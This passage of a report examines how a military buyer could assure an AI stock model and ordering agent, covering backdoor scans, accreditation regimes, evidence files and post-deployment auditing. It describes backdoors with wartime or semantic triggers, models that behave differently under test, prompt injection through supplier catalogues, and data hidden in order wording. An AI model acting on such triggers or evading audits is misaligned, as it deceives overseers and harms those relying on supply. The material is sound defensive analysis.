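On the same assumptions, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This figure assumes that the scan detects 90% of backdoors of the type the attacker used. If the attacker designed the backdoor to avoid that kind of scan, and the scan detects only 10% of such backdoors, the chance after a clean result is still about 1 in 1,050. A clean result is therefore much better evidence against a known type of backdoor than against a new one.

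The air force could measure the detection rate on its own ordering agent rather than borrow Microsoft's figure. One team would make 40 copies of the agent, fine-tune backdoors into 20 of them, and give the other 20 harmless extra training. A separate team would scan all 40 without knowing which were which. This is a small version of what the TrojAI evaluators did, and it is practical because fine-tuning takes relatively little compute. The backdoors should include some that work only occasionally, some triggered by the meaning of the input rather than its exact wording, and some that need two conditions at once. The results would still apply only to the kinds of backdoor the first team planted.

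A report on the delivered agent might then read: "Testers had the weights of the file with this hash. They ran these scans and these paired orders. In trials, the same methods found 14 of 20 planted backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of 20 clean copies. The testers found nothing in the delivered file." A buyer can defend each of these statements, but no test can support the claim that "the agent contains no backdoor". Saying only that "the agent passed security testing" would leave out how accurate the tests were.

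The test report covers one file of model weights, so the testers would have to examine each update that changes them. For a hosted model, the buyer can say only how the service behaved on the days of the test.

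## Accreditation: what is approved, by whom and on what evidence

After the tests, an official has to decide whether the air force will use the stock model and the ordering agent. That official probably didn't run any of the tests and will rely on other people's reports, certificates and signatures. The words "accredited", "certified" and "approved" can refer to four separate acts, but vendors often use them interchangeably.

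### Four acts

Suppose the air force sends its ordering agent to a testing laboratory. An accreditation body has already examined the laboratory's staff and methods and recognised it as competent. This is accreditation of an assessor and does not cover the agent.

A certification body has visited the contractor and certified that the company manages its AI work as a written standard requires. To certify the product as well, the body would have to compare one version of the agent with written requirements for agents of that kind.

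Finally, an air force official authorises the system by accepting the remaining risk and letting it run at the 20 bases. The official may approve a system with no certificates or refuse one with all of them. Older military documents also use "accreditation" for this decision, so a buyer who hears that a product is "accredited" should ask what was accredited and by whom.

| Act | Who examines whom | What they look at | ISO/IEC standards |
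|---|---|---|---|
| Accrediting an assessor | An accreditation body examines a laboratory or certifier | Competence, impartiality and methods | 17011 for the accreditation body; 17025 for laboratories; 17065 for product certifiers; 42006 for certifiers of AI management |
| Certifying a supplier | A certifier examines a company | How the company manages its AI work | 42001 |
| Certifying a product | A certifier examines one version of a product | Whether it meets written requirements | 17065 for the certifier's procedure; a separate standard for the product |
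| Authorising a system | An official of the buyer examines the whole file | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable for a stated use | None; national rules apply |

The international standard ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to be impartial, to employ assessors who understand the field, and to revisit the organisations they accredit. A body whose experience is in soil and blood laboratories would need to find assessors who can judge a scan for backdoor triggers in an AI model.

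Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must show that its methods work and state how uncertain its results are. For backdoor scans the uncertainty is large, and an official would learn more from the uncertainty ranges than from the accreditation logo on the report. If testers find 14 of 20 planted backdoors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 46% to 88%. If they also get two false alarms on 20 clean copies, the interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 1% to 32%.

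Product certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17065, which requires that the person who decides on a certificate did not take part in evaluating the product. But a certifier needs requirements to compare the product with, and there is no established standard for hidden behaviour in AI models. Common Criteria, an older scheme for security products such as firewalls, gives some idea of how one might work. Each certificate applies to an exact version, so a vendor that changes the product needs either a new evaluation or a formal finding that the change was minor. Repeating this process would be hard for an agent that changes every month.

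A company certified to 42001 has an AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and corrects problems. The standard lists 38 controls, including ones for data provenance and dealings with suppliers. A company may leave some out if it explains why in a "statement of applicability". The air force should ask for that document, and for the scope of the certificate, which may cover only one office or product line. The companion standard 42006, published in 2025, covers what the auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. These auditors would ask whether the contractor has a process for checking its training data, but they would not look up the stock level for the hydraulic pump.

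### How the United States authorises a system

A US military information system needs an authorisation to operate, usually shortened to ATO. The Department of Defense has granted these through the Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process from NIST. For the stock model, they would go roughly like this:

1. **Prepare.** The programme names a system owner and an authorising official, who will answer for the decision.
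2. **Categorise.** The owner rates the harm if outsiders read the system's data, alter them or make the system unavailable.
3. **Select.** The owner chooses security controls from NIST's catalogue to match those ratings.
4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place.
5. **Assess.** An assessor checks that the controls work and reports any that don't.
6. **Authorise.** The official reads the security plan, the assessor's report and the list of unfixed weaknesses, then approves, approves with conditions or refuses.
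7. **Monitor.** Staff watch for changes that would alter the risk.

A stock level of six for the pump could pass through all seven steps. The assessor would check who can alter the model file and whether a log records each change. Both controls could work perfectly and still miss the problem, because the contractor set the level before delivery. NIST's catalogue includes a control for provenance records, but NIST leaves it out of the standard selection even for high-impact systems, so someone has to decide to add it. NIST took a helpful step in June 2026, when it finalised guidance that brings supply chain risk into system planning and favours machine-readable data, which would suit a bill of materials.

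In September 2025 the department announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC). The Department of War (2025) criticised the old framework for relying on "static checklists" and manual work that left systems vulnerable and slowed delivery. The new one has five phases, which correspond closely to the old steps according to the chart in the DoD chief information officer's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*. Design covers the first three old steps, and Build, Test, Onboard and Operations match the remaining four in order. An official therefore still has to authorise the system, during the Onboard phase.

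The larger change comes after deployment. Automated monitoring feeds dashboards, and a watch officer can disconnect a system that poses a high risk. The chart also allows a system to join the network partially, with isolation and a further risk review. This would suit the ordering agent, which could spend its first months drafting orders without being able to send any. But the monitoring is designed for cyber threats. The same office's *Strategic Tenets* describes "cyber survivability" in terms of encryption, multi-factor authentication, continuous monitoring and planning for incidents. A dashboard built around these measures would probably not flag an order for the wrong number of pumps.

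The CSRMC also encourages reciprocity, meaning that one office reuses another's assessment. This saves a lot of work when twenty offices use the same cloud service. It also spreads omissions, because if the first assessor did not look for a trigger, the other nineteen offices have no reason to look for one. An assessment made for one use may also not fit another, because an office that uses an agent to summarise market research can tolerate faults that would be dangerous in an agent that buys brake parts.

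The Software Fast Track, which the department launched in mid-2025, is meant to shorten the wait for ordinary software approvals. As announced, it has vendors submit a bill of materials and an outside assessment of their security, which officials then review with the help of automated tools, some of them using AI. The bill of materials would be useful to the air force because it should name the agent's base model. However, the process doesn't test models for hidden behaviour. If a language model reads some of the submissions, a dishonest vendor might also hide instructions to it in the documents.

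### ChatGPT and Grok at Impact Level 5

Cloud services go through a related process, in which the department sorts them by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Impact Level 2 covers public and low-risk information, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 covers more sensitive unclassified information and unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. The department has merged Levels 1 and 3 into the others. The Defense Information Systems Agency gives a cloud service a provisional authorisation at one of these levels. An official in each organisation that wants to use the service then authorises that use.

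On August 31, 2026, the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok to GenAI.mil, which until then had offered only Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the department's press releases indicated all three had cleared Impact Level 5. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work, including logistics.

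Impact Level 5 clearance applies to the environment that stores and processes the data, not to the models. An assessor checks things such as encryption, who can log in, where the servers are and how the operator separates government data from other customers' data. These measures help protect against spying. For example, a model that tried to send a list of fuel orders to an outside address would have to get past the network's controls.

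They offer much less protection against steering. Even with every Level 5 control working, Grok could recommend one manufacturer whenever two parts were equivalent, or ChatGPT could write worse contract terms when a prompt mentioned a certain country. Some spying could also get through, because an agent that is allowed to write to suppliers could encode information in the wording or quantities of an order.

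The department may well have tested how these models behave before it let three million people use them, but the approval doesn't show whether it did. Claude's similar cloud approval, granted before the department called its maker a supply chain risk, didn't show this either.

Timing is also a problem, because officials approved OpenAI's product before staff built most of their custom GPTs (versions that users set up for a particular task). The product launched with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, and more features are to follow. A supply office that wants to rely on a custom GPT should therefore authorise it for that job, and treat the Level 5 approval as evidence about where its data will go.

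### Supplier certification under CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking that suppliers can protect government information. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, Level 1 applies to ordinary contract information and has 15 security requirements. Level 2 applies to controlled unclassified information and has 110 requirements from the NIST standard SP 800-171. The invented air force's repair records would probably call for Level 2. Level 3 is for the most sensitive programmes, and government assessors were to carry out its checks.

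The programme was supposed to work much like the ISO system. The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body that must meet ISO/IEC 17011, would accredit private assessors, who would certify suppliers. From November 10, 2026, many contractors at Level 2 would have needed an outside assessor's certificate to win work.

On July 13 the department suspended that phase. Explaining the decision, officials said the cost was driving small businesses out of defence work, and Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, said there were too few assessors to do the job by November (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). For now, suppliers assess themselves every year at Level 1 and every three years at Level 2. They also affirm each year that they still comply. The government also carries out some assessments.

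The underlying security duties still apply. Contracting officers must remove the outside assessments from new solicitations, but some existing contracts will keep them until the next option or routine amendment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). Two suppliers that call themselves "CMMC Level 2" may therefore have gone through very different checks.

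One American case shows the weakness of self-assessment. In 2021 the defence contractor MORSECORP told the department that it scored 104 for compliance with SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142. The company corrected the score almost a year later, after a subpoena, and in 2025 paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. The case also shows that signed statements have some force, since the company paid for leaving a false one uncorrected.

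More than 1,100 organisations and individuals answered the department's request for comments on reform, and over half supported the pause, according to Davies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, also quotes Davies's broader objection that "compliance doesn't equal security". An assessment is a check at one moment, and CMMC did not cover protecting production-line machinery. The assessors replied by asking how the department would now prove that suppliers follow the rules. Davies conceded that this "is still something that we need to resolve".

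That question seems to deserve more weight than the poll, because much of the poll's sample is firms that would have paid for assessments. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington, who held Davies's job before the suspension, argues against loosening the standard. The Cyber AB defends private, third-party verification but accepts that the programme has needless cost, duplicate paperwork and assessors who interpret the rules differently. It also has an obvious interest in the outcome. *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the reform task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October.

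Whatever the task force decides, the air force would learn fairly little from CMMC about a built-in compromise. CMMC covers whether an intruder could steal the repair records from the contractor. Making break-ins harder also gives some protection against an outsider who wants to alter those records before training, but CMMC doesn't cover what the contractor itself does with them.

### What Congress ordered

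Congress tried to fill some of these gaps with the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must cover model tampering, supply chain attacks and malicious code in model files, and must set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department also had to review its current practices and report on the gaps.

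Section 1513 orders a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, tampering and theft, and requires the department to write the resulting requirements into its procurement rules. The framework applies to model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. It covers companies with a "contract or other agreement", which seems broad enough to include "other transactions", to which many ordinary contract clauses don't apply.

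Most of section 1513 treats the contractor as a potential victim, whose models an outsider might steal or corrupt. A contractor that had compromised its own model could meet many requirements written on that basis by guarding the model carefully. The framework must also extend existing schemes as far as feasible, "including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification framework", but the department suspended that scheme's outside assessments seven months later.

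Section 1533 comes closest to an assessment of the models themselves. It creates a team under the department's chief digital and AI officer to write a standard assessment framework, with performance standards, testing procedures and requirements for documenting how developers made a model. The section doesn't require the framework to cover hidden behaviour, though the team could add it. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Congress also didn't ask for a list of prohibited or high-risk uses, which a 2024 framework issued under President Biden included.

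| What the act requires | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment team (section 1533) | June 1, 2026 | Unclear from public sources |
| AI security policy (section 1512) | June 16, 2026 | No public sign of it |
| Status update on the contractor framework (section 1513) | June 16, 2026 | Unclear from public sources |
| Report on current practices (section 1512) | August 31, 2026 | No public sign of it |
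| Lead organisations for AI applications (section 1533) | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment framework (section 1533) | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Assessment of all major AI systems (section 1533) | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |
| Contractor framework itself (section 1513) | No date | CMMC, which it should extend, is under review |

The department may have sent some of these documents to congressional committees without publishing them, so the lack of public copies is weak evidence that they are late. But contractors and supply officers can't follow a policy that has been shared only with those committees.

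Staffing is another reason for doubt. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, citing Congress's auditor. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that CMMC itself began with a provision in the 2020 defence act and took years to come into effect. It first appeared in contracts almost six years after the act. At the same pace, contractors would face the AI requirements in late 2031.

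The definition of a "major" system also leaves out any system with fewer than 500 users a year, which could exclude important logistics models. If 15 people used the stock model at each of the invented air force's 20 bases, it would have only 300 users, and assessment would not be compulsory even though the model sets stock levels for every aircraft. The number of users is a poor guide to the damage a planning model can do, because one planner's change may affect thousands of parts.

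### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, relies instead on assurance cases and named people. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. The main parts of the ministry appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who answer for how their organisations apply the directive. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

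The American process also ends with a named official, but it organises the evidence by security control. A British team would start from a claim, such as "the ordering agent will not favour a supplier for reasons the air force has not approved". It would break that into smaller claims about the base model, the fine-tuning and the limits on what the agent can send, then give evidence for each and explain why that evidence is enough. This makes it easier to notice a missing test or a conclusion that doesn't follow, such as claiming that there are no triggers because the team scanned the weights for them.

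A team can write a persuasive safety case for a dangerous system. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems, with help from the Ministry of Defence and the company QinetiQ, had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An air force could easily make the same assumption about a model that manages stock and has performed well through years of peace, but that record would not reveal a backdoor set to activate in wartime.

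Naming an officer to approve the system helps only if that officer has the time and knowledge to reject a weak case. The air force could reduce the risk of a bad approval by paying someone outside the project to write the argument against approval, and requiring the officer to answer it in writing.

### From a certified supplier to a trusted product

Salespeople, and sometimes buyers in a hurry, argue that "the supplier is certified, so the product can be trusted". For this to follow, all of these premises have to be true:

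1. A competent and independent assessor certified the supplier.
2. The certificate covers everyone who shaped the product.
3. The standard deals with things that determine how the product behaves.
4. The supplier still followed the standard when it made this version.
5. A supplier that follows the standard would not deliver a compromised product.

The first is the easiest to check, by looking up the certificate and the certifier's accreditation. It is false for a supplier that has assessed itself, as CMMC now permits.

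The second fails for the ordering agent unless the subcontractor and the publisher of the base model also have certificates. Under CMMC, a subcontractor that handles protected information needs its own status. The publisher has never handled the air force's information, so CMMC gives it no reason to apply, even though its training of the base model produced most of the agent's behaviour.

The third depends on the standard. CMMC is about protecting information. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer because its auditors examine how a company manages data and suppliers, but a company with a sound process for checking data can still miss 250 poisoned documents.

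The fourth becomes less certain with time. A Level 2 self-assessment lasts three years, during which the contractor would send the air force 36 monthly updates. The annual affirmations reduce this uncertainty a little.

The fifth premise is false even for an honest supplier, as the SolarWinds update showed. A contractor could likewise pass on a backdoor from its base model without knowing it. A dishonest supplier can also follow a standard, keeping excellent records and securing its buildings, while hiding sabotage in a training script that no assessor reads.

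Certification can still count as evidence. Suppose it halves the chance that a delivered model is compromised, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. With the scan error rates assumed earlier, a flagged model would then have an 8% chance of being compromised instead of 15%, and the air force would still have to investigate it. A buyer who skipped the scan because of the certificate would lose far more information than the certificate supplied.

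### Cost, delay and accepted risk

Outside assessments are expensive for small firms. In its 2024 rule for CMMC, the department estimated that a Level 2 assessment by an outside assessor would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, compared with about $37,000 for a self-assessment. Neither figure includes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements. If the invented air force's subcontractor earns $150,000 for fine-tuning the agent, it might sensibly turn down the job. The contractor would then either raise its price or hire a bigger firm, which may be no better at keeping poisoned examples out of training data.

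Testing the product puts less of this burden on the subcontractor, because the air force or its laboratory pays for the scans. The subcontractor only has to hand over its training examples, scripts and weights, which costs little, though it may object to revealing its methods. There is still a case for CMMC, because the firm would hold purchase orders that a foreign intelligence service might want to read.

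Delaying a system can cost more than assessing it. Suppose an uncompromised stock model would save the air force $10 million a year. An AI-specific review costs $400,000 and delays the system by three months, which loses another $2.5 million in savings. If the model has a 1 in 100 chance of being compromised, and the review has a 50% chance of detecting a compromise, the review would prevent the harm in one case out of 200. On money alone, it is therefore worth doing only if the harm would exceed $580 million (200 × $2.9 million).

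The air force could start using the model immediately for most parts and keep its old stock levels for the parts that can ground aircraft. If those parts account for a tenth of the savings, the delay costs $250,000 and the review becomes worthwhile at $130 million, less than the price of two modern fighters. This calculation leaves out any harm the model causes through the parts it already manages, and nobody can put a reliable price on aircraft that fail to fly in the first week of a war. But it suggests that officials should look for ways to limit a system during the review before they argue about whether to review it.

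Congress has given some weight to speed. Section 1513 directs the Secretary of Defense to weigh the cost of slowing AI development against the security benefits of new requirements. Section 1521 of the same act sets mandatory timelines for the officials who authorise cloud-hosted software, according to the Congressional Research Service. Deadlines are a reasonable response to officials who delay a decision for months, but they become dangerous if an unfinished test counts as a reason to approve. The rules should therefore let an official grant a limited authorisation when time runs out.

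### An evidence file for the stock model and the ordering agent

The air force's authorising official would need the usual security documents and a second set about the AI. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 suggests some of what the second set should contain. It requires software teams that use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved and to include this record in an evidence package, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. The instruction applies to AI that helps to write or test software, but the same record would suit an agent that writes purchase orders.

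The other text is a bipartisan bill that two senators introduced in October. It would make large AI contractors tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights, report serious security incidents within 72 hours and certify every 90 days that their information is still accurate. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, says it would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. The air force's subcontractor would fall far below that threshold, so the air force should ask for the same information in its own contract.

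| Item in the file | Who signs it | What the official can decide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of both models, the agent's standing instructions, and a list of the databases and tools it can use | Contractor, after air force staff check the hashes | Exactly what the authorisation covers |
| Models, versions and datasets behind each product, with every "unknown" marked | Contractor and subcontractor | Where tests have to make up for missing history |
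| Everyone who can change the weights, instructions or updates | Contractor and cloud company | Who could alter the system after the tests |
| Scan results, with the range for the method's detection and false-alarm rates | Laboratory | How much a clean result is worth |
| Stock levels compared with those from the air force's own model, with a reason for each large gap | Air force analysts | Which parts should keep their old levels |
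| Declared restrictions, and the results of lawful test orders | Contractor for the list, testers for the results | Whether the agent might refuse work in a crisis |
| Largest plausible loss before anyone would notice | Air force finance and supply staff | What spending and order limits to set |
| Assurance case, with a written argument against it | Project team and an outside reviewer | Whether the evidence supports the claims |
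| Results of a week's trial without either system | Base supply officers | Whether the air force could switch them off |

Officials are more likely to lack an estimate of the largest loss than any other item, though a rough one takes only an hour. If the agent sends 400 orders a day below the $25,000 limit, averaging $1,500 each, it commits $600,000 a day, or $18 million over a 30-day month, without review by a human buyer. A daily cap, or a human check on a random 5% of small orders, would reduce the amount at risk even if backdoor detection did not improve.

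The decision, which the official would sign by name, could then read: "The stock model with this hash may set levels at all 20 bases, except for the 40 parts listed. The agent with this hash may draft any order and may send orders below $5,000, up to a total of $200,000 a day. The tests would probably miss a trigger based on the meaning of a request, and I accept that risk within these limits for six months."

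The decision should also list the changes that end it. A security patch to the surrounding software could go through the ordinary process. A retrained stock model would need a new comparison with the air force's own levels before it replaced the old model. If the contractor changed the agent's weights, its authorisation to send orders would lapse that day, and the agent would go back to drafting orders for a human buyer to send.

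## Continuous audit after deployment

The official authorised the two systems for six months. In that time the contractor will send six updates, staff will rewrite some of the agent's instructions, and demand for parts will change, so someone has to keep checking that the approved limits and tests still fit the system in use.

*Monitoring* means that the people who run a system watch how it performs. Under *continuous authorisation*, a system's approval has no fixed end date and lasts as long as certain controls keep working. To qualify under conditions the US Department of Defense set in 2022, a programme must monitor its security controls constantly, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software through an approved secure process. In an *audit*, someone independent of both the vendor and the operator checks the monitoring and the controls.

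Suppose the stock model has set the hydraulic pump's level at six instead of eight. Monitoring would record more unmet requests if someone was watching that pump. The system would keep its continuous authorisation, because its encryption, passwords and patches would all be in order. An auditor would recalculate the level from the air force's own repair records and ask the contractor why the two figures differed.

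Official documents don't always distinguish monitoring from auditing. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its fiscal year 2027 defence bill calls for real-time monitoring in the approval process and, separately, for a briefing on "real-time audit capabilities". A programme office that builds and reads its own dashboard is monitoring, not auditing, even if the dashboard updates in real time.

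### Each update is a new delivery

Approval of one version of a model is weak evidence that the next retrained version is free of compromises. Retraining usually changes nearly every weight a little, so comparing the two files can't distinguish a planted change from an ordinary one. Souly and colleagues found that clean training examples do little to dilute poisoned ones, so an attacker doesn't need a large update.

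The risk also accumulates with each update. If each monthly update has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a compromise, the chance that at least one of 36 updates does is 1 − 0.999³⁶, or about 3.5%. An air force that tested only the original delivery would have examined one of 37 versions.

An auditor can check an update against the approved version by giving both the same inputs and studying only the differences. The stock model sets 240,000 levels, one for each of 12,000 parts at each of 20 bases. If February's version changes 3,000 of them, analysts can rank the changes by their effect on aircraft and ask the contractor to explain the top hundred. This comparison would not reveal a backdoor that both versions contain, or a new one whose trigger is missing from the inputs.

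### Checking which model is running

The official approved specific files, identified by their hashes, and the auditor needs to know that those files are producing the answers. On the air force's own servers, staff can hash the weights each time the program loads them, which takes a few minutes even for a 140-gigabyte model. The check should also cover the agent's standing instructions, settings and list of tools, because one new line of instructions can redirect orders without any change to the weights.

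In a commercial cloud, the hosting company controls the machine that computes the hash, so a dishonest host could report the right hash while running something else. Some processors offer a partial remedy called *remote attestation*. As the machine starts, a protected part of the chip records hashes of the software the machine loads and signs the record with a key that the chip maker installed. A host can't forge that signature without extracting the key. But the air force then has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have broken several protections of this kind. Someone could also alter the program in memory after the check, so the auditor should ask for fresh records at unpredictable times.

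If the operator of a hosted model won't release the weights, the auditor can only compare behaviour. Testers record the model's replies to several hundred prompts during approval, and the auditor later slips a few of those prompts into each day's ordinary traffic. A hosted model can answer the same prompt slightly differently depending on what else the server is processing, so the auditor would look for a change in how often the replies differ from the recorded ones. This should expose a host that has switched to a cheaper model, but it would probably miss one that has added a backdoor with a rare trigger.

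### Holding updates and renewing authorisation

The simplest way to control updates is to test each one before it reaches the live system. The contractor sends the update to an isolated copy of the system, which processes real requests but can't send orders. Meanwhile, the bases keep using the approved version.

If an update fixes a weakness that attackers already know about, a 30-day hold would give them 30 more days to exploit it. The contract should therefore require the contractor to send security patches separately from model changes, so that staff can install the patches within days.

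Holding back an update is harder with a hosted model because the operator may retire the old version. The air force could negotiate a fixed version and, say, 90 days' notice before the operator retires it. If the operator won't agree, the agent should only draft orders, and a person should send them.

A change calls for a new authorisation if it affects what the system decides, what it has the power to do, or who can alter it. For the two products, the official's conditions on patches, retraining and new weights could grow into a fuller set of rules:

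| Change | Effect on the authorisation | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch to the surrounding software | Continues | Weights, instructions and tools still have the approved hashes |
| Stock model retrained on new records | Continues with the old levels until analysts accept the new ones | Differences from the old version and from the air force's own model |
| Any change to the agent's weights, including compression | Lapses for sending orders | The full set of scans and paired orders |
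| New standing instructions | Lapses if they affect the choice of supplier, quantity or price | The same orders under the old and new instructions |
| New tool, database or spending power | Doesn't cover the addition | The worst the agent could do with it |
| New host, or new owner of the contractor | Review within 30 days | Who can now reach the weights and updates |
| New use, such as planning war reserves | Doesn't cover the new use | Tests designed for that use |

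An authorisation can also become outdated even if nobody has changed the system. If the air force replaces half its aircraft, the stock model will receive inputs unlike any the testers used. The official could set a range for each of flying hours, fleet size and order volume, and require a review when any of them moves outside its range.

### Secret tests and tamper-evident logs

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised the standard laboratory emissions test and cut pollution while it ran. Researchers at West Virginia University found far higher emissions when they drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Similarly, a contractor who knows the test orders could train an agent to handle them perfectly.

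The auditor should keep a private bank of test orders, made by altering details in old ones, and should not tell the contractor which orders the agent got wrong. With a hosted model, the operator sees every test order, so each should be used only once. A bank of 2,400 orders would last a year at 200 a month. Test orders also have to look ordinary and pass through the live system, so the auditor needs a reliable way to cancel them before a supplier ships the goods.

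In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recompute every later hash, so the air force should send the newest hash each night to an office outside the programme. A rewritten log would not match the hashes that office holds.

Each log entry should record the request, the documents the agent read, the hashes of the model and its instructions, the resulting order, and the person or rule that released it. Auditors need the documents because a supplier's catalogue may contain the instruction that hijacked the agent.

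A hash chain doesn't prove that the log is complete. An agent that writes its own log could leave out an order, so separate software should record each order as it leaves the system. The auditor can then compare the log with invoices from suppliers, who have good reason to list every order because they want to be paid.

### A second model and a count of the shelves

After approval, the air force can keep running its own stock model alongside the approved one and send any large disagreement between them to an analyst. This works only if the two models tend to make different mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of one program, each written separately by a student. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Two stock models trained on the same repair records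 have even more in common than those programs did.

A language model from another developer could review each order the ordering agent drafts. A malicious line in an invoice might hijack the reviewer too, so the reviewer should receive only the part number, quantity, price and supplier. It could then compare these with past orders without reading any text that an outsider wrote.

These checks all rely on electronic records, some of which the AI systems help to create. Counting the parts on a shelf provides evidence that they didn't create. For each part, the auditor can check that:

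opening stock + deliveries − issues − disposals = closing stock

The storekeeper should do the count without seeing the expected answer. A mismatch could mean theft, a false delivery record or a plain mistake.

Random counts across the whole inventory are poor at finding a narrow attack. If someone has falsified the records for 40 of the 12,000 parts, a random sample of 59 parts has only an 18% chance of including at least one of them. But if 400 parts can ground an aircraft and all 40 are among those, a random sample of 29 from the 400 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

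A base with the wrong pump level would pass this check, because it would hold the number of pumps its records showed. To find the level the system is using, the auditor adds the pumps on the shelf to those on order and subtracts any unmet requests. The auditor can then compare the result, say six, with the eight that the air force's own model recommends.

Stock records also contain many honest errors. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that contractors had lost more than a million spare parts for the F-35 fighter since 2018. When errors are that common, a single mismatch would be weak evidence of a compromise. An auditor would learn more by checking whether mismatches were more common for parts the agent ordered than for parts a human buyer ordered.

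### How long it takes to detect a small shift

Suppose the stock model's forecasts are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 20% of demand. A compromise then lowers every forecast by 3%. The auditor averages the errors and raises an alarm if the average is too far below zero.

The average of n independent errors has a standard deviation of 20/√n per cent. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor sets the alarm at 1.645 of these standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the compromise, the 3% shift must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the alarm. Therefore:

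3 = (1.645 + 0.84) × 20/√n

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (20/3)² ≈ 275

With 275 observations, the average has a standard deviation of 1.2% and the alarm is at 2.0%. The number needed depends on the square of the shift, so large shifts are much easier to detect:

| Shift in forecasts | Independent observations needed | Time for one part, at one observation a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 2,470 | 206 years |
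| 3% | 275 | 23 years |
| 10% | 25 | 2 years |
| 30% | 3 | 3 months |

Nobody can wait 23 years, so the auditor has to combine data from many parts. Even with 12,000 parts, a single month may not provide enough data, because the errors are not independent. If the air force cancels an exercise, demand falls for hundreds of parts at once, and averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share.

If the errors for any two parts have a correlation of ρ, then m parts provide as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 12,000 parts provide as much information as about 20 independent observations a month, so the auditor would need 14 months if each month's errors are unrelated to the last month's. If the errors in successive months have a correlation of 0.5, the wait roughly triples, to almost three and a half years.

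A second model shortens the wait. Both models miss the same cancelled exercise, so that error disappears when the auditor subtracts one forecast from the other. If the difference between the two forecasts normally has a standard deviation of 5% of demand, detecting a 3% shift takes 18 independent observations instead of 275. The auditor can also compare the forecasts on the day they come out, without waiting to see what the bases order. But the auditor needs to know the average gap between the models from a period when both were sound.

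Repeated testing creates more false alarms. An auditor who runs a single pooled test on independent data every month, at a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing each of the 12,000 parts separately at the same rate would produce about 600 false alarms a month. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would lower the pooled test's yearly chance of a false alarm to about 1%, but would raise the number of observations needed from 275 to about 690.

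Averaging forecasts across all parts can also hide an attack on a few of them. If someone shifts the forecasts for 40 parts by 3%, the average across all 12,000 moves by 0.01%. The auditor should therefore group the parts by what an attacker might want, such as grounding one type of aircraft or sending more business to one manufacturer.

Small shifts in orders may not justify much continuous auditing. If the air force spends $200 million a year on parts and a compromise inflates its orders by 3%, it loses $7 million over 14 months. That would pay for a small audit team, but the loss is far less serious than a shortage that grounds aircraft in a war.

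### A trigger that waits for war

A backdoor that cuts stock levels only in wartime would produce no shift in peacetime. The formula divides by the size of the shift, so when the shift is zero, no number of observations is enough to detect the backdoor.

The air force can create the missing conditions in an exercise. It would run the approved files on an isolated copy of the system and give them data from the first month of an imagined war, with flying hours up by half, wartime priority codes and urgent requests from damaged bases. If the model then lowered the stock levels for forty critical parts, analysts would see stock falling while demand rose. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and a small stock model could probably run them all overnight.

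The inputs used in the exercise have to look real. Military exercise messages usually carry the word "exercise", and an attacker could train a backdoor to stay inactive whenever that word appears, so the messages should leave it out and use plausible dates and unit names. Such inputs would reveal parts of the air force's war plans, so contractor staff should not have access to the isolated copy. Even a realistic exercise can't include a trigger that only the attacker knows, such as a code that an enemy plans to put in a supplier's price list on the first day of a war.

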